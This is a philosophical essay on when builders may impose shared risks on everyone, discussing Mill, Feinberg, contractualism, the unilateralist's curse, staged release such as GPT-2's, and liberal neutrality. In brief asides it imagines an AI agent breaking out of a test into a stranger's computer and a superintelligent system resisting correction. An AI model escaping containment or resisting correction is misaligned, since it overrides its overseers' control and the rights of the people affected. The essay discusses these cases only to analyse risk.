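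Defenders of builders can still find support in Mill. He thinks every restraint is an evil in itself, and he warns that governments easily abuse preventive powers, since almost any freedom could make some crime easier. If people used poisons only for murder, a government could rightly ban their sale. But poisons also have innocent uses, so Mill prefers warning labels and a register of buyers. This presumption of liberty favours mild controls over bans, but it allows preventive action before anyone has been harmed.

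Mill does not require harm to be certain, either. When conduct creates "a definite risk of damage" to another person or to the public, he treats it as a matter of morality or law rather than liberty. If a man wants to cross a bridge that might be unsafe, others should warn him and then let him choose, because the danger is his own. That reasoning would not justify marching a crowd across the bridge without asking them.

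A government sometimes has good reason not to interfere with conduct that harms others, perhaps because interfering would do more harm. Mill says that people who act in such cases should judge themselves all the more strictly, because nobody else can hold them to account. On this view, someone building a technology has extra reason for self-criticism when the state wisely leaves them alone.

### Harm as a wrongful setback

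Mill never defined harm precisely. The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg tried to do so in *Harm to Others* (1984), which he summarises at the start of *Harm to Self* (1986). On Feinberg's definition, an act harms another person only if it both sets back their interests and wrongs them by violating their rights. A boxer who breaks his opponent's nose sets back the opponent's interests but does not wrong him, because the opponent agreed to fight. The definition also excludes acts that violate someone's rights but leave them no worse off.

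Feinberg's harm principle is more modest than Mill's. It holds only that preventing harm to others is always a good reason for a criminal law, if the law would work and no equally effective measure would be less burdensome. Other reasons can outweigh it. In *Harm Principles*, Edwards observes that the literature contains many harm principles, and that objections to "the" principle often apply to only some of them.

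Duff and Marshall (2015) distinguish two versions of the harm principle and give each a role in deciding what to criminalise. The first concerns whether the conduct is itself harmful, and the second whether banning it would prevent harm. Suppose a chemist designs a poisonous additive and locks the formula in a safe. Designing it harms nobody, but a ban on designing it might prevent harm if thieves are likely to open the safe. Builders will prefer the first version, since it permits most preparatory work. Feinberg's own wording is closer to the second.

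Few people who build a risky technology are certain to harm anyone, so Feinberg also needed a rule for risks. He tells legislators to weigh the probability of the harm, its magnitude, and the value of the risky conduct to the person doing it and to everyone else. The graver the possible harm, the less likely it has to be for a ban to be reasonable, but people should accept more risk when the conduct is more valuable. An ambulance driver may reasonably drive at a speed that would be reckless for someone late for dinner.

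Feinberg also considers what he calls accumulative harms, which many acts cause together. When petrol contained lead, no single motorist's exhaust did measurable damage, but the exhaust from millions of cars damaged children's brains. The makers of the additive could not reasonably have defended it on the grounds that each tankful was harmless. For such cases, Feinberg recommends regulation between blanket permission and blanket prohibition, such as a limit on emissions.

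### Two projects with the same expected deaths

Risk analysts often weigh the probability of a loss against its size by multiplying the two. Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) lists this product, the statistical expectation value, among the main technical meanings of "risk". An invented example shows how much that number can leave out.

Suppose the world has 8 billion people. Project A gives each of them an independent one-in-a-million chance of death. Project B carries a one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies, and otherwise harms nobody. Each person faces the same risk under either project, roughly that of a 250-mile car journey. The expected number of deaths is also the same, at 8,000, which is one-millionth of 8 billion.

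| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's risk of death | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Expected deaths | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Most likely outcome | About 8,000 deaths | No deaths |
| Chance that nobody dies | Effectively zero | 99.9999% |
| Chance that everyone dies | Effectively zero | 0.0001% |

In Project A the individual risks average out, as they do for an insurer with many customers, and the chance that the death toll falls between 7,700 and 8,300 is more than 99.9%. In Project B everyone lives or dies together, so 8,000 is the average of two outcomes, neither of which is close to 8,000.

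People disagree about which project is worse. Someone who thinks mainly about victims may prefer B, since A's builder can be practically sure of killing thousands of people and B's will almost certainly kill nobody. Others may prefer A because they focus on the worst possible outcome, and humanity would survive A's. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99% of people, because it would also destroy the future humanity might have had.

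Feinberg can't easily use Parfit's reason. He holds that a child born with a handicap generally can't complain that its parents wronged it by conceiving it, because its only alternative was never to exist. By the same logic, B would not harm people who never come into existence. But Feinberg has another reason to think B's harm is graver. He argues that some interests outlive the people who hold them, so later events can still harm those people. Parents, for example, want their children to flourish long after the parents are dead. Most of A's victims would leave behind others who could look after such interests. B would leave no one, and would also defeat any surviving interests of people already dead. So even a legislator who counts only harm to people who have lived should rate B's possible harm as worse than 8 billion ordinary deaths.

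Real legislators will also have far less precise numbers than those in the example. Hansson notes that specialists sometimes reserve the word "risk" for decisions in which people know the probabilities, and people seldom know them for a new technology. The roughly 10% chance of extinction that many experts reportedly see in future AI advances is a matter of judgement, and it is 100,000 times the risk in Project B.

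### Justifying a risk to each person

Contractualists object to adding up deaths at all. T. M. Scanlon, whose *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) is the best-known statement of the view, holds that people should act on principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each objection must come from an individual on their own behalf, so many small complaints can't combine to outweigh a serious one. In Scanlon's example, a worker is trapped in a television transmitter and receiving painful electric shocks, and rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks the station must rescue him however many people are watching.

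Contractualists have to decide how to weigh people's complaints about risky conduct. On the ex post view, which Scanlon originally took, they give full weight to the complaint of a person who will be injured, even though nobody yet knows who that is. On the ex ante view, they consider each person's prospects at the time of the decision and discount a possible injury by its improbability.

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante view with an example in which a virus will kill a million children unless doctors vaccinate them. One vaccine would save every child but leave each with a lasting impairment. The other would give each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. Doctors who choose the riskier vaccine know that about 1,000 children will die, but Frick thinks they can justify the choice to every child, because it gave each one the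 better prospects. The same reasoning lets Frick count numbers without adding up complaints, because when all members of a group face the same danger, a policy that saves more of them improves each member's chances.

An ex ante contractualist will therefore have little objection to Project A. If it gives each person something worth more to them than avoiding the risk of a 250-mile drive, nobody has a strong complaint, even though about 8,000 people will die. The contractualist will judge Project B almost the same way, since each person's risk of death is identical. People who care about what survives them would have a slightly stronger complaint against B.

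Some of the best support philosophers have offered for permitting large risky projects is more demanding than it looks, because it requires the benefits to reach each person the builder exposes to risk. An average gain is not enough, since an average adds up gains and losses across different people. A farmer who would bear the risk but never receive the medicines a project produces can still object.

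On the ex post view, about 8,000 people will lose their lives to Project A, and nobody else's convenience can outweigh that. Project A would be acceptable only if stopping it would deprive someone else of something comparable, such as their own life. Project B is harder to judge. If contractualists give full weight to any death that might occur, B is as objectionable as A, but so is almost everything people do. If they instead discount by the chance that anyone dies, the complaint against A keeps almost all its force, while the complaint against B shrinks to a millionth of its full weight. Ex post contractualists could then find it much easier to justify a project that might end humanity than one that would kill 8,000 people.

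Each view also has problems outside this example. Planes occasionally crash onto people on the ground, so ex post contractualists seem to have to condemn air travel. *The Luckless and the Doomed* argues that the ex post view is still defensible. It accepts that the view appears to prohibit a range of valuable activities and looks for a way to avoid this. Scanlon replied that people could reasonably insist on careful precautions but not on avoiding every risk.

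Rüger argues in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that the ex ante view has implications most contractualists would find very hard to accept. Frick himself considers one such case, in which a state proposes to choose a few citizens by lottery and force them into fatal medical experiments that will benefit everyone else. The plan improves each citizen's prospects before the draw. Frick answers that the state must be able to justify every stage of the plan to each person when that stage happens, and it can't justify the experiment to someone whose name it has just drawn.

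Frick's condition matters for projects that run for decades. The first sellers of leaded petrol could perhaps have described its danger as a small risk that everyone shared. Once doctors knew that children living beside busy roads were absorbing more lead than others, a company that kept selling leaded petrol owed those children in particular a justification.

Another difficulty is that a one-in-a-million risk may reflect only ignorance. Suppose a version of Project A kills exactly the people who carry a rare gene, and nobody has a test for it. The builder can truthfully tell each person that their risk is one in a million, but 8,000 of them are already certain to die. Steuwer, in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, proposes discounting complaints only for objective risk, meaning chances that are really open, and not for ignorance. The carriers' complaints would then keep their full weight.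 This seems right about the carriers, but regulators would find the proposal hard to apply because they often can't tell which kind of risk they are dealing with.

Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, doubts that any such repair will work, concluding that many contractualist principles are aggregation under another name and that the rest are viable only for a few unusual cases at the margins of social life. Project A gives this criticism some force. If all complaints are individual, exposing one person to a one-in-a-million risk is as hard to justify as exposing 8 billion people to it, though the first project will probably kill nobody and the second will kill thousands. Anyone who thinks that the scale of a project matters in itself has to consider the number of people affected at some point. Contractualists can accept this and still plausibly insist that a good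 total does not justify the project to the person who bears the burden.

### Reciprocal risks and fair systems

Everyone imposes some risk on others, by driving or by going to work with a cold. In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), the legal scholar George Fletcher thought the important question was whether people impose these risks on one another. Two pilots flying in the same area expose each other to similar danger, so neither automatically owes the other damages if they collide. But if a plane falls on a house, the people inside were not endangering the pilot. Fletcher argued that victims of such nonreciprocal risks have a right to compensation unless whoever injured them has an excuse. He thought this protects individuals better than asking whether the risk was worth taking overall.

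A project that affects everyone usually fails this test by a wide margin. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide, so the chance that a particular stranger's driving will kill you this year is, very roughly, one in ten trillion. The builder of Project A or B exposes you to about ten million times that risk. Rival builders might impose similar risks on each other, as the two pilots do, but the people underneath impose no comparable risk on them.

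A single project's one-in-a-million risk is tiny compared with all the risks a person already faces from other people, as a builder could point out. But people accept much of that background risk because they are all allowed to do the things that create it. If 10,000 builders each ran a Project B, the chance of extinction would be about 1%.

Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no compelling moral reason to care about reciprocity as such, and argues that two other considerations override it: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the risky activity. Neither consideration helps builders much. Builders can avoid the risk by not building, whereas other people can't avoid it at all, so the builders' defence has to rest on how widely they share the benefits. Fletcher's test also concerns who should pay compensation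 after an accident, and extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive it.

Hansson's own account of when people may impose risks centres on benefits. Everyone has a prima facie right not to face risks that others create, meaning that a good enough reason can override the right. Others may expose a person to risk if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Road traffic can meet this condition if the rules are fair and the roads serve non-drivers as well as drivers.

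Some projects that affect everyone can also satisfy the harm principle. Smallpox vaccination is a close real counterpart to Project A, since it killed roughly one in a million first-time recipients. But it protected the people who took that risk, and by 1980 health workers had eradicated a disease that had killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century. Leaded petrol is much harder to justify on this principle, because motorists and manufacturers got most of the benefit while children breathed the fumes.

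The case for Project B depends on what it offers. About 60 million people die each year, or 7,500 in every million. If the project permanently prevented 1% of those deaths, it would cut the average person's annual risk by 75 in a million, which far outweighs a single one-in-a-million chance of disaster. At a 10% chance of disaster, the same benefit would take more than 1,300 years to make up for the risk. A technology that halved all deaths would take about 27 years, so it would not be absurd for someone who expects enormous medical gains to accept even a 10% risk, if only living people's chances of survival count.

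Hansson requires more than a favourable balance of benefits and risks. The exposure must also be part of a system, and a private builder's hopes about future medicine do not amount to one. Someone would have to ensure that the treatments reached the people who bore the risk, including those who could not pay, and apply the same rule to the next builder. Without such arrangements, a project might still turn out well for everyone, but nobody could say beforehand that its risks were part of a fair exchange.

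### When a whole trade disappears

Some of the largest changes that technologies bring involve no harm in Feinberg's sense, because they severely set back people's interests without violating their rights. Britain had more than 200,000 handloom weavers in the 1820s, and by the middle of the century power looms had put most of them out of business. The weavers lost their income and standing, but the factory owners had not touched their looms, and nobody has a right to keep their customers.

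Mill's example of a competitive examination seems to fit the weavers only in part. They did lose a competition, but examination candidates know what they are entering and can usually take another exam, whereas the weavers had learned their trade long before anyone turned it into a contest with machines. Mill defends competition as good for the general interest, and he adds that such conflicts of interest between individuals often arise from bad social institutions. His argument permits inventors to compete with weavers as long as the arrangement serves people generally, including the weavers, but it does not give inventors a right to ruin them.

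A way of life can disappear even more quietly. Snowmobiles reached the reindeer herders of Finnish Lapland in the 1960s, and the anthropologist Pertti Pelto studied their effects among the Skolt Sámi. Nobody forced families to buy them, but as snowmobiles took over, herding on skis soon became impractical, and many families who could not afford the machines and their fuel gave up herding. A herder who complained about this would not be accusing any neighbour of wrongdoing.

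One response is to widen the idea of harm. The philosopher Joseph Raz thought that people need an adequate range of options to lead autonomous lives, and that failing to secure this for someone can count as harming them. The herders who lost their living might then have a complaint, if their remaining options were too limited. But Tahzib explains in *What is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle* that, on Raz's view, judgements about harm depend on earlier judgements about people's rights and duties. Two people could accept the harm principle and still disagree about the snowmobile, because they disagree about what neighbours owe each other.

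Holtug (2002), in *The harm principle*, points out that if the idea of harm is widened to include any bad effect on another person, the principle no longer protects individual liberty. The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt found this happening in American politics. When Chicago closed bars and liquor shops in the 1990s, the city's campaign focused on damage to neighbourhoods and barely mentioned the morality of drinking. Campaigners against pornography and prostitution also shifted from moral arguments to arguments about harm. Once both sides of a dispute can claim to be preventing harm, the principle does little to settle it. Defenders of builders can reasonably fear that such arguments will be used against new technologies too, since any successful invention will make somebody worse off.

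### Wrongs that leave no mark

Another response is to keep the definition of harm unchanged and look for wrongs that don't require it. In *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), the philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagines letting himself into your house while you are out and taking a nap in your bed. He brings his own sheets, damages nothing and leaves no trace, so you never find out. He has wronged you without harming you, because you have the right to decide who uses your house. Ripstein concludes that the harm principle is mistaken, a conclusion he defended against critics in *Legal moralism and the harm principle* (2007). He proposes instead that the law should protect each person's independence, so that nobody may use another person's body or property without permission.

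Courts have long taken a similar view about land. *Intentionally Inflicted Physical Harms*, a casebook chapter, includes *Dougherty v. Stepp* (1835), in which a man entered another's unfenced land in North Carolina with a surveying party and measured part of it as his own. He marked no trees and cut no bushes, and the trial judge told the jury that this was no trespass. The higher court disagreed and held that every unauthorised entry is a trespass and that the extent of the injury affects only the damages.

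Defenders of the harm principle have a good reply. The North Carolina judges said that the law infers some damage from every unauthorized entry, even if it is only trampled grass. And a law against trespass prevents harm even if a particular trespass does none, since people who could never keep strangers out of their bedrooms would be much less secure. That is enough to justify the law under the version of the principle that concerns prevention. Ripstein can answer that the secret nap would be wrong even without such consequences. He seems right, but a government can ban trespass without settling that question.

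Ripstein's argument does cover some conduct that Feinberg's definition misses. If a company puts a trace of a chemical into everyone's blood, it uses their bodies without permission, even if the dose is too small to hurt anyone. An AI agent that breaks out of a test and enters a stranger's computer, changing nothing, is much like the surveyor. In both cases, the people affected can object without proving an injury.

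It does not help the weavers or the herders, though, because the factory owners did not trespass on anything that belonged to them. Under Ripstein's account, people have a right to what they already have, but no right to make others keep their surroundings suitable for using it. A defender of builders can add that this limit is desirable, because if every unchosen change in people's surroundings were a trespass, nobody could open a shop or publish a disturbing novel without all the neighbours' permission.

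This reply succeeds against the claim that the factory owners wronged the weavers, but it does not show that the state had no right to regulate the looms. Feinberg was asking what conduct a government may make criminal, and the state could have helped the weavers without making machine weaving a crime. It could have taxed power looms to support displaced weavers or set a minimum wage for the trade. Mill's principles for commerce would apply to both measures, and the main question would be whether they did more good than harm. The weavers asked Parliament for wage protection in the 1830s. Parliament refused, and it may have been right that the scheme would not work, but Mill's principles entitled it to consider the request.

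## Experiments that cannot be confined to those who choose them

Even when a government is entitled to regulate a new technology, it may do better to leave it alone, because people often discover what a technology does only when somebody tries it. On this view, toleration is partly a way of learning, since people who put up with a project they dislike can find out whether they were wrong about it.

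### Learning from other people's choices

Mill makes this case in the third chapter of *On Liberty*. Since people are fallible, he wants them to be free to try different ways of living, and he expects practice to show which ways are worth copying. He expects only a few people's experiments to improve on what everyone already does, but he thinks life would stagnate without those few. He credits Europe's progress to its classes and nations, which took different paths and rarely succeeded for long in forcing one another onto the same one. When people are free, he writes, there are "as many possible independent centres of improvement as there are individuals".

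The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson uses Mill's life as the model of such an experiment. His father brought him up on Jeremy Bentham's theory that pleasure is the only good, and at twenty he fell into a long depression that poetry helped him overcome. Anderson treats this as a test that the theory failed. Schliesser (2024), in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*, notes how first-personal this idea of an experiment is. Mill tested a view of the good life by living it himself, and readers of his *Autobiography* can learn from the result without going through the depression.

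Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, gives an economic reason for leaving decisions to many people. Much useful knowledge is local and soon out of date. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and no ministry could collect such facts in time to use them. Prices let people act on what others know, a little as Polanyi's puzzle-solvers do by watching each other. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it, though hardly any of them know why it became scarce.

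Hayek explains how a society uses knowledge its members already have, not how it discovers whether a new product is dangerous. He even allows that well-chosen experts may be the best judges of scientific knowledge. Prices also reflect only what buyers and sellers care about. The price of leaded petrol depended on what motorists would pay, and a parent who wanted less lead in the street had no way to bid against them.

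In a 1940 lecture, which leontrolski's *Karl Popper on rewrites* (2022) reproduces, Karl Popper recommends that governments reform society one institution at a time, so that a mistake does limited damage and people can easily correct it. The alternative, which he calls Utopian engineering, remakes the whole of society from a blueprint. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* adds that he thought people also learn less from sweeping reforms, because when many institutions change together, nobody can work out which change caused which effect. Popper rejects the Utopian claim that only a large experiment is realistic, on the grounds that a person who opens a new shop is running a small experiment in real society.

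He was writing about politicians, and part of his argument concerns dictators, who silence the complaints they most need to hear. Private companies seldom have that power. But his point about learning applies to anyone who draws up the blueprint, and a company that expects its product to transform work, medicine and government at once resembles the Utopian more than the shopkeeper.

### What an experiment needs

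In 1825 Robert Owen opened a cooperative community at New Harmony, Indiana. It fell apart within about two years, but it was a nearly ideal experiment in living. Other reformers were founding communities on other principles, so there were several separate trials. Most Americans stayed outside, and anyone could compare their lives with the members'. The failure cost Owen much of his fortune but did not ruin nearby towns, and the members were able to stop and go home.

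Popper would have been less impressed, because he thought an isolated village could reveal little about how socialism works under normal conditions. But the reforms he favoured rely on much the same things: separate trials, something to compare them with, limits on how large a failure can be, and a chance to stop. A project that affects everyone puts all of these at risk.

Separation between trials is the easiest condition to lose. Suppose two countries try to cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere, each using its own method. The effects mix in the atmosphere they share, so a farmer whose rains then fail can't tell which method was responsible, or whether either was. The same problem arises when the effects of companies' rival products mix.

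Leaded petrol exposed everyone to lead, which made it hard to find an unexposed group for comparison. Robert Kehoe, who ran an industry-funded laboratory, tested people who had little to do with cars, including villagers in Mexico. He found lead in them and concluded that some lead in the body was natural. But the villagers ate from lead-glazed pottery, so they were a poor comparison. Patterson and his colleagues eventually found a better one in Peruvians who had died long before the car was invented. Their bones contained far less lead than those of modern Americans.

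Comparisons over time can also help people learn about a technology that reaches everyone. As American refiners cut the lead in petrol, the average level of lead in people's blood fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980. But in this case, some of the clearest evidence came from reducing the technology's use, half a century after leaded petrol went on sale.

Experiments also need limits on how badly they can fail, since nobody can learn from a mistake that kills everyone. Smaller disasters can also spoil an experiment. Popper warns that people who have made great sacrifices for a blueprint become attached to it, and that powerful interests come to depend on its success. Both groups then have reason to explain away bad results.

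This also makes it harder to stop, whereas Owen's followers could end their experiment by leaving. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, describes what David Collingridge called the dilemma of control. While a technology is new, people can still change it but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, they may have built so much around it that changing it is very hard.

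Mill confines experiments to people acting at their own risk. He admires exceptional individuals who see further than the crowd, and inventors might count themselves among them, but he lets such a person claim only "freedom to point out the way". Compelling others to follow, he says, would destroy their freedom and corrupt the leader. He also warns that the spirit of improvement is not always a spirit of liberty, since "it may aim at forcing improvements on an unwilling people".

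### The unilateralist's curse

Having many independent centres of improvement is an advantage so long as each mostly affects itself, but if any one of them can change everyone's life, the danger grows with their number. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* why this is so even if all of them mean well. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a small number of rabbits to Australia in 1859, saying that they could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but had not. Rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

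In one model, several parties can each carry out a project alone, and each wants what is best for everyone. Nobody knows the project's true value, so each party makes its own estimate, which is as likely to be too high as too low, and acts if that estimate is above zero. Only one party needs to act, so the most optimistic estimate determines whether the project goes ahead, however pessimistic the others are.

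Now suppose that the project is in fact harmful, and that each party has an independent 5% chance of misjudging it as good. The chance that a given party holds back is 0.95, and the chance that all *N* of them hold back is 0.95 multiplied by itself *N* times. The chance that somebody goes ahead is therefore

1 − 0.95<sup>*N*</sup>

This comes to 5% with one party, about 40% with ten, about 64% with twenty and more than 99% with a hundred, even though each party is as careful as the lone one was.

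The 5% figure depends on how harmful the project is compared with how badly people tend to misjudge it. If their errors follow a bell curve, 5% corresponds to a harm about 1.6 times the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the errors spread. Milder harms are easier to miss. When the harm equals one standard deviation, each party has about a 16% chance of getting it wrong, and with four parties the chance that at least one does is about 50%.

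A similar effect occurs in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Large groups can make good estimates because individual errors tend to cancel out in the average, but in Bostrom and colleagues' model the outcome doesn't depend on the average.

The model leaves out greed and rivalry, which would presumably make matters worse. It also leaves out a selection effect that the three philosophers mention when discussing who should vote on a project. Some people could have acquired the ability to carry out the project but didn't, because they thought it was a bad idea. The parties able to act are then more optimistic than the population they came from, so 5% may be too low for them.

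### Holding back when others disagree

As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity. A party that could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the bias. It might first share evidence and arguments with the others. If they still disagree, it can estimate the project's value assuming that its own original estimate is the highest. In one version of the model, a party with one counterpart should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54 standard deviations. With three counterparts, the threshold rises to one standard deviation.

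A party can also keep its opinion and defer only in what it does, a policy the paper sums up as "comply in action, defy in thought". It could obey existing law or accept a majority vote. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, though that person could still make mistakes. Biologists took a more sensible approach in 1974, when they paused experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following February, they met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety guidelines. Deferring to national law works less well for a project with worldwide effects, because the most permissive country can let it go ahead, just as the most optimistic party could if each party decided alone.

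The arithmetic depends heavily on the errors being independent, and they seldom are. Rival laboratories read the same papers and hire from the same universities. If twenty of them all relied on a single forecast with a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one mistakenly went ahead would be 5%, not 64%. Defenders of builders can fairly say that the usual figures exaggerate the danger, but shared errors also make majority voting a weaker safeguard. When twenty parties err independently 5% of the time, the chance that a majority of them is wrong is less than one in a billion. If they all rely on the same forecast, that chance is 5%, the same as for one party deciding alone.

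Parties can also learn from each other's reluctance. Suppose a project is as likely to be good as bad, and each party judges such projects correctly 95% of the time. If a builder thinks the project is good but one independent judge thinks it is bad, the builder should go back to even odds. If a second independent judge also thinks it is bad, the chance that it is good falls to 5%. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* therefore rejects the view that the curse afflicts every kind of agent. Bostrom and colleagues agree that perfectly rational parties could escape it, even without talking to one another, but they doubt that humans can do the calculation. Parties also can't always share their evidence, because sometimes, as with the recipe for a pathogen, the evidence is what some of them want to keep secret.

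The bias reverses when everyone holds a veto. Suppose a good project needs the agreement of twenty parties, each with a 5% chance of wrongly refusing. The chance that at least one of them blocks it is again about 64%. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council hold such vetoes, since any one of them can stop most resolutions. Under the principle of conformity, a party with a veto should use it less, just as a party that can act alone should act less. The principle therefore gives opponents of new technology no reason to demand that every country or company consent.

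The most popular objection is that many people whom later generations admire acted against the judgement of nearly everyone around them. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, though most colleagues with access to them presumably thought they should stay secret. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the principle might have done badly historically, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* quotes this concession against them. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that churches and governments used to discourage independent action so strongly that the curse may have been a useful corrective. Today, by contrast, prizes for being first encourage scientists to act independently.

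That answer is plausible but hard to test. A better one, for projects that affect everyone, is that the historical record includes only gambles that humanity survived. The record is good evidence that societies should tolerate people like Ellsberg, but it is much weaker evidence about gambles that could kill everyone.

### Treating new technology as an experiment

A drug company that sold a new cancer treatment to the whole population without trials would cause an outcry. Philosophical Disquisitions (2016), a philosophy blog, asks why nobody wanted comparable trials before the iPhone, when the consequences of near-universal smartphone use were also uncertain. Van de Poel thinks that any technology with little operating experience behind it is a social experiment, whether or not anyone calls it one, because even careful forecasters will miss some of its effects. In his view, people should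 therefore design the experiment deliberately and ask when it is acceptable.

Medical researchers normally need the informed consent of each subject. Van de Poel thinks this is the wrong test for technology. It would give every affected person a veto, however large the benefits to society, and the information people would need may not exist yet. He instead draws sixteen conditions from broader principles of medical ethics and from codes for research on human subjects.

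| Aim | Van de Poel's conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | Use other reasonable ways of learning about the risks first; monitor the results while respecting privacy; be able and willing to adapt or stop; contain risks as far as reasonably possible; scale up deliberately; stay flexible and avoid lock-in; do not undermine society's resilience |
| Doing good | Have reasonable grounds to expect social benefits; settle who is responsible for running, monitoring and stopping the experiment |
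| Respecting people's choices | Inform the subjects; obtain approval from democratically legitimate bodies; let the subjects influence the experiment; let them withdraw |
| Fairness | Leave vulnerable people out, protect them further or make sure they particularly benefit; share hazards and benefits fairly; make harm reversible or, if that is impossible, compensate for it |

A project that affects everyone fails the withdrawal condition by definition. It can still be acceptable, because van de Poel regards each condition as a duty that stronger moral reasons can override. Taking lead out of petrol also changed everyone's air, and nobody could opt out. But he includes the right to withdraw partly to stop majorities from sacrificing a few people for the general good. When nobody can withdraw, it matters much more that the people affected have real influence and share fairly in the benefits.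 He does not rank the conditions, so two people could agree on all sixteen and still disagree about a project that meets twelve of them. He would accept this, since he offers the conditions as a framework for argument rather than a checklist.

Van de Poel also distrusts alarming forecasts. His example is "grey goo", a scenario in which tiny self-copying robots consume all the matter on the planet. Even Eric Drexler, who devised it, came to think it unlikely, and van de Poel complains that such stories distract people from more important problems. Builders could fairly say the same about predictions of human extinction if those predictions were equally far-fetched. But learning by trial and error is safe only if people can survive the early errors, and they can't establish that by trial and error, so somebody has to forecast the worst outcomes at least well enough to rule them out.

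### Where staged release stops helping

The obvious way to meet many of these conditions is to release a technology in stages. A developer lets a small group use it, studies the results and widens access if they are good. 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, says on a project page that supporters and opponents of new technologies both tend to treat their introduction as a one-off decision. A staged release replaces that decision with a series of smaller ones and allows time to gather evidence. As long as the early users are volunteers and only they are affected, the trial is much like New Harmony, and the case for tolerating it is strong.

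But a staged release can catch a harm only if it shows up while the trial is still small. Leaded petrol had something close to a staged release. It first went on sale in Dayton, Ohio, in 1923. In 1925, after several workers making the additive had died, the manufacturer suspended sales and the US Surgeon General appointed a committee, which examined about 250 men, many of them drivers and garage workers. The committee found no good grounds for a ban. It warned that wider use over a longer period might prove more dangerous and asked for further research, but sales resumed in 1926. The committee had only a few months and did not examine children, who suffered the worst damage over decades of leaded petrol use.

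Other technologies spread by themselves, so even the smallest release may become a full one. A gene drive is a genetic change that nearly all of an organism's offspring inherit, instead of the usual half. Biologists could use one to stop mosquitoes from carrying malaria. They can learn a good deal by studying the insects in sealed cages. The next step might be a trial on an island, but a few mosquitoes carried away by boat could spread the change elsewhere.

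The early stages of developing superintelligence would be tests on weaker systems, which may not show whether a very capable one would resist correction. If the danger begins at some threshold, the last safe stage and the first unsafe one might look alike beforehand. A developer who proposes to cross that threshold can't justify it by saying that everyone learns from experiments, because the value of those experiments depended on being able to stop them. The developer needs some other reason to think the step is safe, such as a proven method of control.

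Releasing a technology in stages also works only if rivals respect the stages. In February 2019 OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but released only a small version, fearing that people would use the full one to produce misleading text. It published larger versions over the following months while it looked for signs of misuse, and released the full model in November. By then two graduate students at Brown University had put their own copy of the full model online. They argued that plenty of others could do the same, so withholding the model would achieve little. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, and they may well have been right, but anyone able to copy a far more dangerous system could make the same argument.

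## Liberal neutrality when a technology changes everyone's options

A technology can end a way of life without harming anyone in Feinberg's sense, as the snowmobile largely ended herding on skis in Lapland. People who lose the life they preferred may still ask their government to intervene. Defenders of the technology's builder can answer that liberal neutrality forbids this. They can argue that since some citizens want the new life and others want the old one, a neutral government should permit the technology and let everyone choose. This argument looks like ordinary toleration. Richard Arneson's *Liberal neutrality on the good* (2003), which criticizes neutrality, explains that supporters see it as extending religious tolerance to every dispute about how to live.

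### Reasons, aims and effects

*Liberal Neutrality* (Patten 2012) defines several senses in which a government can be neutral. A government breaches neutrality of justification if it favours a church because it thinks the church is right about how to live. It breaches neutrality of aim if it tries to make the church grow, even for some other reason, such as a belief that churchgoers commit fewer crimes. A government that floods a valley to generate electricity may have no opinion about the monastery there, but it breaches neutrality of effect by making the monks' way of life harder to follow than other people's.

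John Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that neutrality of effect is impossible, because any just constitution influences which ways of life gain and keep followers over time. If people are free to leave a strict religion, for example, it will probably keep fewer members than if leaving were a crime. A government that tried to cancel every such influence would have to restrict the freedoms that produced it. Rawls therefore accepted only neutrality of aim. He also accepted that some worthwhile ways of life would die out, because no society has room for them all.

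According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, other defenders of neutrality generally mention neutrality of effect only to set it aside. The notes cite Steven Wall's argument that they do this too quickly. Rawls shows that no government can promise every way of life equal success, but a government may still be able to prevent a particular unequal effect, and his argument doesn't rule out trying.

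Patten thinks neutrality of justification and neutrality of aim are too easy to satisfy. Legislators might make the majority's church official because they expect this to strengthen the state's authority, with no view on whether its doctrines are true. Their intentions would be neutral, but they would still have favoured one religion. Neutrality of effect is too hard to satisfy, because almost every policy violates it, including freedom of religion.

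Patten's alternative is neutrality of treatment, which compares how much a government helps or hinders different ways of life. A philanthropist can give two charities equal sums without making them equally successful. Similarly, if a council opens a field to all team sports in a town with hundreds of softball players and only a handful of cricketers, the cricketers may never manage a game. On Patten's view, the council has still treated both groups neutrally. If it taxed softball equipment at 15% and cricket equipment at 25%, it would be treating them unequally even if nobody changed sports.

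A government can treat people neutrally by setting general rules and leaving the rest to private choice, as it does when it protects basic liberties or relies on the market. It can also provide things almost everyone needs, such as a fire service, or give comparable support to different activities, for example by building a skateboard park for some residents and a swimming pool for others.

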